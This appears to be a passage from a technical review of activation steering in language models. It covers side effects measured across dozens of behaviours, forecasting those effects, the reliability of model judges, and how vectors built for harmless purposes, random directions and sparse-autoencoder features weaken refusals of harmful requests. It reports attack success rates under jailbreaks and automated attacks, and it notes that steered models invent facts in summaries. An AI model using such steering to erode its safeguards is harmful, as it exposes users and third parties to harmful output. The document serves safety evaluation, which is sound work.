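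The researchers used Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and computed a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour from about 50 contrast pairs. The table of results has rows only for behaviours whose vectors reliably moved their own scores in the intended direction. It has columns for all 67 behaviours, because steering can affect a behaviour even if nobody knows how to steer it.

The test prompts must also give each behaviour a chance to appear. Empathy, for example, can't be measured in a reply to a request for a sorting function. Ong and colleagues therefore tested every vector on 16 prompts from each of six groups: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing, and requests that sound harmful or nearly so.

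For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent. One condition was that the text's perplexity, which measures how improbable it is under the unsteered model, rose by no more than 20%. They then generated 20 answers per prompt, four at each of five evenly spaced strengths in this range. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours. This produced about 128,000 answers and more than 8 million scores for each steered model.

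Suppose one prompt gives these average scores for initiative while the program steers for some other behaviour:

| Steering strength α | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score s | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

The slope of the best-fitting straight line is

slope = Σ (α − ᾱ) s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ is the average strength, here zero. The top of the fraction is −0.036 − 0.019 + 0 + 0.023 + 0.050 = 0.018, and the bottom is 0.001, so the slope is 18 points per unit of strength. The average of this slope over all 96 prompts is the cell. If the average were also 18, multiplying by the width of the range, 0.04, would give a total effect of 0.72 points on the four-level scale.

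A straight line summarised most prompts reasonably well. Among the significant effects, a test for curvature rejected the straight line for 12% to 23% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected by chance, and adding a curve improved the fit only slightly. This partly eases Hewitt's concern that one vector can cause different behaviours at different strengths. But the method would miss the clearest cases, in which a behaviour appears halfway through the range of strengths and vanishes by the end, because the slope would be near zero and the matrix would show no effect.

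Testing the 3,432 cells for each Gemma model at the usual 5% threshold could produce about 170 false positives by chance. Ong and colleagues compared each average slope with its variation across prompts, then applied a correction that aims to keep false positives to about 5% of the effects reported. They also rebuilt the matrix separately from each half of the prompts, and the cells had a similar order in both versions, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

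Steering with random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength changed scores by only about 0.007 points. This control covered just six cells, but the change was well below the smallest effect the main experiment could detect, which was 0.10 to 0.12 points.

### A third to a half of pairs are linked

Side effects were common in all three models.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
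| Behaviours with a working vector | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Pairs with a significant effect | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Median significant effect, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effect exceeded by the strongest tenth | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

A typical vector therefore changed between 22 and 33 other behaviours, most of them slightly. On Gemma-3-4B, steering for initiative changed 36 behaviours, while steering for harmful-intent detection changed 9. The largest effect on that model was a 1.09-point rise in initiative, caused by steering it to explain its policies clearly when it declines a request. The same vector also lowered the punchiness of advertising copy by 0.89 points. Effect sizes aren't comparable between models because each model tolerated a different range of strengths.

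A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix in every model. It approximates the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j as a_i b_j, where each steered behaviour has a number a_i and each measured behaviour has a number b_j. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching have high values of b, and punchiness and minimal answers have low ones, so the pattern is a trade-off between elaboration and terseness. A vector that makes answers more elaborate tends to increase the first group of behaviours and reduce the second.

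The judge could have created this pattern by scoring longer answers higher on many behaviours. Ong and colleagues checked for this and found that, in unsteered answers, the strongest shared pattern in the 67 scores explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. After they adjusted every score for answer length, the trade-off still dominated the matrix. The vectors with the largest values of a tended to lengthen answers most, but length alone did not account for the changes in content.

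The trade-off does not explain every side effect either. After Ong and colleagues removed the trade-off pattern, 43% to 50% of the significant effects kept more than half their size, and at least 80% kept the same direction. Side effects involving safety behaviours came mostly from outside the trade-off on the Gemma models, but the trade-off contributed substantially to them on Qwen.

The size of an effect depended more on the behaviour affected than on the behaviour steered. The measured behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in effect size, while the steered behaviour alone explained 5% to 15%. SteeringSafety supports this, since social behaviours and normative judgement were sensitive whichever area the researchers steered. An operator could therefore begin an audit with behaviours that have proved sensitive before, even when the vector is new.

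### Why similarity between vectors predicts little

The cosine between two behaviours' steering vectors can't reliably predict side effects, although a low value is commonly treated as a sign of safety. Cosine is symmetric, but for many of the measured pairs, the side effect depends on which behaviour is steered. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

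Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. There were 39 of these opposite-sign pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 95 on Gemma-3-12B and 53 on Qwen. Most passed a stricter test that required both effects to be reliable at once, including all 39 on Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model.

Let M_AB be the effect on B of steering A, and M_BA the effect on A of steering B. Any similarity score has the same value in both directions, s(A, B) = s(B, A), so a rule based only on that score must predict the same number p for both effects. Its total squared error is

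(M_AB − p)² + (M_BA − p)²

The best choice of p is the average of the two effects, which still leaves an error of ½(M_AB − M_BA)² that a better similarity measure would not reduce. If the effects are 0.3 and −0.2, the best prediction is 0.05 for both, which has the wrong sign for the second.

Steering towards A can raise B while steering towards B lowers A, even if the model responds linearly. In the previous section's notation, the effect of v_A on behaviour B is g_B · v_A, where g_B describes how B's score responds to each entry of the activation. The reverse effect is g_A · v_B. Suppose activations have two entries, with v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0, 1), g_A = (1, −0.5) and g_B = (0.5, 1). Each vector raises its own behaviour's score by 1, but v_A also raises B's score by 0.5 and v_B lowers A's by 0.5. The vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine is zero and does not predict either side effect.

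Ong and colleagues tested how much of the variance in the matrix could be explained by similarity scores. They left out one behaviour at a time and predicted its row and column from the rest. The ordinary cosine explained at most 19% of the variance. The best of several variants explained 23%, but the best variant differed between model families, so choosing it requires already having the matrix. The cosine between a vector and the refusal direction also did not predict changes in refusal (see the next section).

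Asymmetry only partly explains these low figures. Ong and colleagues split the matrix into a part that is equal in both directions and a part that reverses sign. The reversing part held 35% to 41% of the total squared size, so a perfect symmetric score could have captured roughly 60%. That figure is approximate because it includes measurement noise and each vector's effect on its own behaviour, but it is far above 23%, so the scores in use must also miss much of the part that is equal in both directions.

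### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

The two-entry example suggests comparing v_A with an estimate of g_B instead of with v_B, as Ong and colleagues' forecasting method does. The method treats the steered behaviour as a direction to add and the affected behaviour as something to detect, so the forecast effect of steering A on B can differ from that of steering B on A.

1. **Collect ordinary answers.** The researchers generated 1,288 to 2,039 answers per model without steering. They recorded the activations at the layer where steering would take place and at another layer four or five layers later. The judge scored each answer on all 67 behaviours.
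2. **Train a probe for each behaviour.** A probe r_j is a list of weights that predicts the judge's score for behaviour j from the activation at the later layer. Even a behaviour with no working steering vector can have a probe.
3. **Learn a propagation map.** This is a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. Training minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large entries in W.
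4. **Combine them.** The map turns the steering vector v_i into an expected change at the later layer, Wv_i. The forecast is (Wv_i) · r_j. A positive value means that steering i should strengthen behaviour j, and a negative value means that it should weaken it.

Including the map W can reverse a forecast. Suppose v_i is (0, 1), the later layers turn it into Wv_i = (0.5, 1), and the probe is (1, −0.2). The probe's dot product with v_i is −0.2, which predicts a weaker behaviour, but its dot product with Wv_i is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which predicts a stronger one.

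Ong and colleagues tested the method by holding out one steered behaviour at a time and ranking its expected effects from most negative to most positive. The table gives the average rank correlation between the forecast and measured effects, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the behaviours' written definitions | 0.074 | 0.086 | 0.103 |
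| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Best-known cosine variant (whitened) | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Probe without the map | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probe with the map | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Effects copied from the most similar measured vector | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Estimated limit set by measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

Whitening rescales activations so that the directions in which they normally vary most don't dominate the cosine. The full method did better than both cosine scores on all three models, but remained far below the limit. An operator who already has a matrix for the model would do better to copy the effects of the most similar vector.

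The direction of a change can matter more to an operator than its rank. The method predicted the correct direction for 68% of the tenth of effects it forecast to be largest on Gemma-3-4B, 78% on Gemma-3-12B and 71% on Qwen. Always guessing the more common direction was right in 50% to 58% of cases. However, the ordinary cosine scored 66%, 75% and 67% on the effects it flagged, and a matched comparison could not distinguish the two methods. The method's advantage in predicting direction is therefore mainly that it can cover more behaviours, because a probe does not need a steering vector for both behaviours, as a cosine does.

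The method is most reliable when it finds a large effect, giving the correct direction for 90% to 97% of the flagged effects that were among the largest tenth. But it flagged only 18% to 23% of those large effects. Flagging half of all pairs instead would find 62% to 69% of them and give the correct direction for 85% to 88% of those found, but an operator would have a much longer list to check.

The forecast is also a weak predictor of the size of effects. If an operator tested the five behaviours with the largest forecasts for a vector, between 25% and 34% of them would show effects among the largest in the matrix. Testing the five behaviours that other vectors had affected most on average would raise this to between 42% and 54%. An operator could use those averages to choose which behaviours to test, and the forecast to suggest which way each will move.

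Two choices in the evaluation make the method look better than it might be in practice. The table covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably in unsteered text. On all 67, the correlations were 0.221, 0.299 and 0.267. Ong and colleagues also tuned the penalty in the map against measured side effects of the behaviours they had not held out. With a fixed penalty, the correlations in the table would be 0.269, 0.326 and 0.352, so on the Gemma models the map's advantage over a probe alone depends on this tuning. An operator who had never measured a side effect on the model couldn't tune the penalty this way.

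Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. When the researchers replaced the map's prediction with the actual change in activations during steering, the correlations were 0.327, 0.447 and 0.343, an improvement only on Gemma-3-12B. When they instead trained new probes on measured side effects, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. As in AxBench, a direction that detects a behaviour well does not always produce it.

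### Fine-tuned models and free-form summaries

Whether a steering vector has side effects may depend on the model's training. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues compared steering against social bias in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, and in fine-tuned ones. Steering suppressed stereotyped behaviour in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned models.

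Raedler and colleagues point out that aggregate scores can hide which answers steering changed. For example, the share of acceptable answers would rise by ten percentage points whether steering removed ten stereotyped answers in a hundred or ten irrelevant ones. They propose measuring "intervention fidelity", or how well an intervention changes what it is supposed to change. They suggest that fine-tuning may increase side effects by concentrating activations along fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more. This remains a hypothesis, but it matters because people mostly use fine-tuned models. Repeating SteeringSafety on the pretrained versions of its three models would test whether fine-tuning increases side effects more generally.

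Free-form writing also reveals errors that a multiple-choice test can't. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models as they summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They built difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, using 100 contrast pairs for each.

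Moderate steering strengths worked for every property except toxicity. On the news articles, the average sentiment of the smallest Llama model's summaries, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from −0.08 to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. Beyond about 2, the summaries got worse. The models began to invent facts that suited the target, sometimes adding happy events when steered towards positive sentiment and unpleasant ones when steered towards negative sentiment. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target.

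Invented facts are a particularly awkward side effect because readers can't detect them from a fluent summary alone. Braun and colleagues found more of them when steering for sentiment than for readability, probably because a model can simplify its wording without changing the facts, while the easiest way to make a summary of a grim article cheerful is to change the events it describes.

Steering towards toxicity worked differently, probably because safety training had suppressed toxic output. The vector usually had little effect until its strength passed 2, and then many summaries became loops of toxic keywords. Steering Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model towards toxicity also made its summaries more negative, as expected given that insults are nearly always negative. Plenty of negative writing contains no insults, which may explain why steering the model towards negative sentiment did not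 make its summaries noticeably more toxic.

Apart from that link, the vectors generally left the other measured properties unchanged. This result and that of Ong and colleagues could both hold for the same vector, although they seem to conflict. The four properties allow only 12 ordered pairs, and none of the properties corresponds to initiative or giving examples, where Ong and colleagues found some of their largest effects.

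Text quality declined less in larger models. These models also responded more strongly to the target, so they were not simply less sensitive to the vectors. But larger models may not have fewer behavioural side effects. In Ong and colleagues' matrices, Gemma-3-12B had many more significant links than Gemma-3-4B, perhaps partly because it could be steered more strongly while staying fluent.

### How far to trust model judges

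Most of these measurements depend on other models. In SteeringSafety, GPT-4o scores the social behaviours, Llama-3.3-70B checks for invented facts, and the safety classifier LlamaGuard-4 decides whether a model has complied with a harmful request. Simple text matching scores most of the multiple-choice tests. The finding that social behaviours are the most vulnerable therefore depends on a model judge, unlike the finding that scores on multiple-choice reasoning tests are stable.

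Ong and colleagues rely on a judge even more heavily, because every cell of the matrix comes from one. The judge reads a definition of the behaviour and an example for each level, and assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 4. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the recorded score is their weighted average, 2.7. This average can change even when the most likely score stays the same, which helps to explain how the study could detect effects of about a tenth of a point. A human reader may not notice a change of that size.

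A second judge from a different model family, Qwen-3.6-27B, rescored some of the answers and ranked them very similarly, with a correlation of 0.93. A quirk of one judge is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but both models could make the same error about what "initiative" means. Agreement with human judgement was much weaker. One researcher, who did not see the judge's scores, corrected model-drafted ratings of 20 answers for each of 15 of the most important behaviours. The correlations with the judge ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, and only four behaviours reached the pass mark of 0.70 that the researchers had set: harmful-intent detection, empathy, the use of analogies and simplicity for novices.

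Initiative and giving examples were among the 15 and did not pass. Most of the largest side effects on Gemma-3-4B were on these two behaviours, including the losses of 0.90 and 0.92 points from steering towards minimal answers. The same uncertainty applies to the forecasts, because the probes are trained on the same judge's scores.

Braun and colleagues mostly used smaller classifiers and formulas, which they checked against model judges. These tools also have problems with damaged text. At steering strengths above 2 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one readability measure indicated that the summaries had become simpler, while another indicated that they had become more complex. The automated scores could not reliably detect subtle fabrications either.

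Human ratings of steered answers would help most where the evidence now depends on a judge alone. Several people could compare steered and unsteered answers to the same prompts, without knowing which was which, and say which shows more initiative or gives more examples. A few hundred such comparisons for the largest effects would add little to the work of producing and scoring the 128,000 answers behind each matrix.

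## How harmless steering weakens refusals

Safety training teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a steering vector built for a harmless purpose can make them refuse less often. Researchers have studied this side effect more than any other. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that get a harmful answer. The requests may be plainly worded or may be jailbreaks, which are disguised to get past the model's safeguards.

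### How many directions control refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues calculated a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Removing this direction stopped models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests, so refusal seemed to depend on a single direction. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions that affect refusal, as well as "cones", which are continuous ranges of such directions.

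Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions it takes to control refusals. They computed sets of one, two, three and five directions for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, then checked whether adding each set caused refusals and whether removing it stopped them. One direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and further directions barely helped. On Qwen, directions computed in three different ways all worked, so control did not depend on finding one particular direction.

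Removing one direction from a model's activations can be enough to stop a refusal, even when another direction also contributes to it. For example, suppose r₁ and r₂ are perpendicular, and a model refuses when its activation h makes h · r₁ + h · r₂ greater than 5. If a harmful request makes each term 4, the total is 8 and the model refuses. Removing either direction leaves 4, so the model answers. A steering vector that points opposite to r₂ could also stop the refusal, even though its cosine with r₁ is zero.

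Refusals that don't come from safety training were much harder to control. When Wang and colleagues instructed the models to refuse every request, even five directions could not reliably control the refusals. Removing those directions had little effect on Llama and made Qwen's text incoherent. Removing the safety-refusal directions also did little to stop these refusals. Two studies of "refusal" may therefore be measuring behaviours that the model represents differently.

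### Vectors for compliance and for JSON

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) took the position of a developer who steers a model to make it more useful. They built two vectors from harmless data. The compliance vector is meant to stop the model from refusing harmless requests. It comes from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful answer. The JSON vector comes from 400 requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. To steer with this vector, the program sets each activation's component along it to the average for JSON requests, much like affine editing at α = 1.

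Both vectors had their intended effect on all three models tested. On Gemma-7B, for example, the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers from 69% to 81%. The researchers then gave the steered models 400 harmful requests, first as written and then with an automated attack that revises each request in response to the model's answers. The table gives the attack success rates.

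| Model | Requests | Unsteered | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | As written | 0% | 11.5% | 16.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Revised | 77.0% | 88.8% | 94.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | As written | 2.0% | 20.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Revised | 71.0% | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-7B | As written | 3.2% | 15.5% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-7B | Revised | 71.0% | 90.2% | 93.5% |

Two other automated attacks also succeeded more often on the steered Llama-2 model, but these tests used only 50 requests. The smallest increase, from 10% to 14%, amounts to two requests.

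The result for compliance is not very surprising, since the vector was built as the opposite of a refusal vector. The developer had little to gain from steering Llama-3-8B, which refused only 2% of harmless requests beforehand. The vector could lower that rate by at most two percentage points, while harmful answers rose by 36.5 points.

The JSON result is better evidence of a side effect, because none of the data used to build that vector concerned refusal. Some of the increase may come from the format itself, and a comparison with an unsteered model told to answer in JSON would show how much. The abstract of the ICML conference version of *Steering Externalities* reports that vectors for truthfulness and reasoning also weaken safeguards.

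### The first few words of an answer

Xiong and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the first few tokens of the answer. The probability of an answer y to a request x splits into two factors:

P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) × P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens)

Earlier work suggests that safety training works mostly by making openings such as "I'm sorry" very likely. A model usually continues as it began, refusing after an apology and helping after the start of a helpful answer. The compliance and JSON vectors both make apologetic openings less likely, the first by making cheerful agreement more likely and the second by making an opening bracket more likely.

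As evidence for this explanation, the researchers compared the probabilities that the steered and unsteered models gave to each token of some fixed answers. The difference was largest in the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then quickly levelled off. This fits the explanation but does not establish it, because a JSON vector would change the first token most even if that had no effect on safety. A more direct test would be to leave the first few tokens unsteered and check whether refusals return.

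The researchers also found that steering moved the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. On a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the activations at layer 30, about 60% of the steered harmful requests crossed the line between the two groups. That percentage is hard to interpret because t-SNE distorts distances and the researchers drew the line on the map rather than in the full activation space.

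### A safety test that steered models pass

A developer can test a steered model on plainly worded harmful requests and still miss that its refusals have weakened. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models to reduce over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used five methods, including difference of means, a linear probe and ReFT-r1. To preserve refusals of harmful requests, they included examples of such refusals in the data used to build the vectors and chose the steering strength that best separated harmless requests from harmful ones.

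The tests for side effects were of three kinds. General tests measured fluency, academic knowledge and mathematics. Control tests measured the behaviour most closely related to the one being steered, here the refusal of plainly harmful requests. Robustness tests measured refusal on 2,500 jailbreaks, made by combining 100 harmful requests with 25 existing ways of disguising them.

Steering generally reduced over-refusal, and the models mostly passed the general and control tests. The table gives their safety scores and the range of changes across the five methods. A score of 100 means that a safety classifier found no harmful answers.

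| Model | Plain requests, unsteered | Change | Jailbreaks, unsteered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | −10 to +1 | 55 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88 | −3 to +5 | 60 | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | −8 to +1 | 92 | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92 | +4 | 60 | −16 to −10 |

To explain this, Goyal and Daumé compared the Qwen model's activations for different kinds of request. Jailbreaks produced activations much closer to those of harmless requests than plainly harmful requests did. Suppose a model refuses when some internal reading of harmfulness is above 5, and a harmful request reads 12 when stated plainly but 6 when disguised by a jailbreak. A vector that lowers every reading by 2 moves the plain request to 10, which the model still refuses, and the disguised one to 4, which it now answers.

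A plain-request test can also miss an effect because its scores start near the maximum. Steering with the difference-of-means vector lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on jailbreaks from 55 to 27. If these scores are treated as percentages of safe answers, the same change in log-odds would lower its score on plain requests only from 97 to about 91. The measured score fell to 93, which was not a statistically significant change. Steering may therefore have weakened both kinds of refusal in this model by similar amounts, with only the jailbreak test sensitive enough to show it. This does not explain the results for Gemma-2-2B, which became slightly safer on plain requests and less safe on jailbreaks.

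A safety test should include requests that the unsteered model only just refuses, because steering changes its responses to these first. It should also disguise harmful requests in several ways, including some that were not used to choose the vector and its strength. Goyal and Daumé warn that a vector tuned against known jailbreaks may still fail against new ones. They found the same gap between ordinary and harder tests when they steered models to rely on a supplied text instead of their own knowledge. The models still answered accurately without a text, but irrelevant or misleading texts led them astray more often.

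### Random directions as a control

Some of the weakening of refusals may be unrelated to what a vector represents. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random directions to the activations of Llama, Qwen and Falcon models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and tested them on 100 harmful requests. The share that got a harmful answer rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model. The paper's 2026 conference version reports a lower range, 1% to 13%.

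The researchers also steered with features learned by sparse autoencoders. Some of the most damaging features had harmless labels such as "Portugal" and "brand identity". Of 1,000 features, 353 made a model answer at least five of the 100 harmful requests, and the worst made it answer 35. But 387 of 1,000 random directions also made it answer at least five. In the first version of the study, the average rate of harmful answers was 2 to 4 percentage points higher for sparse features than for random directions, while the conference abstract calls the two comparable. So the concept of Portugal probably has no special connection with safety, and pushing the activations far enough in almost any direction seems to carry some risk.

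The JSON vector raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%, which is within the range that random directions produced in other models. Adding a random vector of the same length at the same layer would show how much of that increase is due to JSON. The random control in Ong and colleagues' experiment barely changed their scores, but it was very small and most of their prompts were not harmful, so it could easily miss a few extra answers per hundred harmful requests.

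Korznikov and colleagues considered whether their random directions happened to point against the refusal direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in a thousand would have a cosine below −0.05 with it, so strong overlap cannot explain 387 cases. Weak overlap might still matter if the steering vector is long enough, but another of their findings is better evidence against that. A direction that made a model answer one harmful request usually did not work on requests from other categories. If every direction worked by weakening the same refusal signal, they should all tend to affect the same requests, the ones the model was closest to answering anyway.

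### Can the refusal direction predict the damage?

If harmless vectors weaken refusals by pointing against the refusal direction, an operator could check the cosine between a vector and that direction before steering. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that this check works very well. They tested nine vectors made by contrastive activation addition on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests in plain words and with two simple disguises. Steering changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points in most tests with plain requests, but raised it by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50 with disguised ones.

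A vector's label did not always indicate whether steering with it would make models more or less safe. Steering towards sycophancy generally made them less safe, but steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made them answer fewer harmful requests. That second vector points the same way as the refusal direction. It also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, which an operator who measured only attack success would have missed, counting the change as an improvement.

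For each vector, Li and colleagues measured how fast the attack success rate (ASR) rose with steering strength:

slope = [ASR(1.5) − ASR(−1.5)] / 3

They then compared this slope with the vector's cosine with the refusal direction. Across six models and three kinds of request, 17 of the 18 correlations were between −0.78 and −0.99, so vectors that pointed against the refusal direction weakened refusals the most. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B with one of the disguises, where the correlation was 0.15. Steering changed the attack success rate by only 1.4 points on average in that test, so there was little effect to predict.

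Ong and colleagues ran a similar test with about 50 vectors on each of three models and found no such relationship. If the cosine worked as a safety check, vectors more similar to the refusal direction should make models refuse more, so the correlation would be positive. After adjusting for the range of steering strengths, they found correlations of −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. The upper limits of the 95% intervals were 0.06, 0.15 and 0.19, which rules out even a moderate positive correlation on these prompts.

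The choice of model cannot fully explain the disagreement, because both studies used Qwen2.5-7B. On plain harmful requests, the first study found a correlation of −0.96 between cosine and attack success on that model, while the second found a correlation of −0.11 between cosine and refusal. But the two experiments differ in almost every other way.

| | Study that found a strong link | Study that found none |
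|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 9, for traits such as sycophancy, openness and a survival instinct | About 50, for working habits such as initiative and thoroughness |
| Source of the vectors | Answers to multiple-choice questions | Prompts that bring out or suppress a behaviour |
| Layer in Qwen2.5-7B | 19 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Test prompts | 100 harmful requests, plain or disguised | 96 prompts, of which 16 sound harmful or nearly so |
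| Outcome | Share of requests that get a harmful answer | Average score for how strictly the model refuses |

The last two differences probably matter most. A request to fix a program or write a scene gives a model little reason to refuse, and only one-sixth of the prompts in the second study test safety. The refusal score also counts heavy caveats and redirection, which may depend on different directions than refusing to help with a crime does. Ong and colleagues say that their prompts do not test resistance to jailbreaks. The two results can both be correct, because the cosine may predict harmful answers for one family of vectors but fail to predict general caution for another.

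Even in the first study, though, a vector with a low cosine can still weaken refusals. When Li and colleagues subtracted the refusal component from each vector, making the cosine zero, the average change in attack success shrank by only 15% to 25% on the five larger models. For Qwen2.5-14B with one of the disguises, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the vectors also affect other refusal directions, or that later layers recreate the component. A third possibility is that all nine vectors share something else, such as a tendency to agree, that weakens refusals and happens to vary with the cosine.

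Other results also suggest that a low cosine with the refusal direction doesn't guarantee safety. One of the five methods that Goyal and Daumé tested makes its vector perpendicular to a direction for genuine refusals, but safety scores on jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points. Random directions are also nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, and steering with them still produced harmful answers.

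The most useful next experiment would test the second study's roughly 50 vectors for Qwen2.5-7B on the first study's harmful requests, using each study's refusal direction. If the strong correlation reappeared, the choice of prompts and outcome would explain the disagreement. If it did not, the link would probably be specific to the nine original vectors or how they were built. Until then, an operator can treat a strongly negative cosine as a warning, but should test a vector on harmful requests regardless of its cosine.

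## Isolating a behaviour with sparse features and single neurons

A steering vector computed from two sets of texts includes every difference between them, which may include part of the refusal direction or a general tendency to agree. Researchers have tried to build narrower vectors by splitting activations into many small components and steering with only those that belong to the target behaviour. Most get the components from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they have to train, while others avoid this training by using the model's own neurons.

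### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of a finished language model, usually at a single layer. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list a of feature activations, most of them zero. Its decoder turns that list back into an approximation of h, written ĥ:

a = f(h W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = a W_dec + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec. The function f turns most entries into zero. If d_j is row j of W_dec, the second line is the same as

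ĥ = b_dec + Σ_j a_j d_j

The row d_j is the decoder direction of feature j. It has as many entries as h, and the decoder adds it to the reconstruction in proportion to the feature's activation. Steering with the feature means adding αd_j to the residual stream, as with any other steering vector.

The training loss has two parts:

|h − ĥ|² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The first part of the SAE's training objective rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features inactive. Some SAEs penalise the number of active features, while others penalise the sum of their activations, as in Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*. When the penalty is the sum, a network could halve it without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. To prevent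 this, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas fix the length of each decoder direction at one.

A third design keeps only the k largest feature activations. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, trained an SAE of this kind on 77 million activations from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. Each of these activations has 4,096 entries, and the SAE represents it with at most 256 of its 65,536 features.

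The SAE's training loss doesn't measure meaning or how later layers use a direction, so a feature it learns may not be one that the model itself uses. People usually label the feature after training by reading the texts that activate it most, and this label may not describe the effect of adding the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations.

### Steering Target Atoms

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang and colleagues used SAE features, which they call atoms, to filter an ordinary contrastive vector. Their method, Steering Target Atoms, has five steps. For a safety vector, they are:

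1. **Encode both answers.** The program runs the model on each of N questions with a safe answer and again with an unsafe one. It encodes the activation at every answer token and averages each feature over the answer.
2. **Compare the averages.** For each feature j, Δa_j is its average over the safe answers minus its average over the unsafe ones.
3. **Compare how often the feature fires.** Δf_j is the share of safe answers on which feature j is active at all, minus the same share for unsafe answers.
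4. **Apply two thresholds.** The program keeps Δa_j if it is at least τ_a and Δf_j is at least τ_f. Otherwise it replaces Δa_j with zero.
5. **Map back to a vector.** The program multiplies each kept difference by the feature's decoder direction and adds the results, v = Σ_j Δa_j d_j.

The firing-frequency threshold removes features whose average differs only because a few answers activated them strongly. Here is an illustration with four invented features and activations of three entries, using thresholds of τ_a = 1 and τ_f = 0.2:

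| Invented feature | Δa | Δf | Decoder direction | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining a request | 3.5 | 0.70 | (1, 0, 0) | Yes |
| Warning of danger | 1.2 | 0.35 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Yes |
| Legal vocabulary | 2.1 | 0.05 | (0, 0, 1) | No, too few answers |
| Step-by-step instructions | −2.5 | −0.65 | (0, 1, 0) | No, more common in unsafe answers |

The steering vector is 3.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4.22, 0.96, 0). Using all four features would give (4.22, −1.54, 2.1), which equals the ordinary difference vector if the SAE reconstructs activations perfectly. The filter removed the push towards legal vocabulary, as intended.

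Filtering also changed the effect on step-by-step instructions. The ordinary vector pushes away from them by 1.54, while the filtered one pushes towards them by 0.96, because the direction for warnings partly overlaps with the one for instructions. Dropping a feature from the sum doesn't make the vector perpendicular to that feature. An operator who wanted that would have to subtract the overlap separately.

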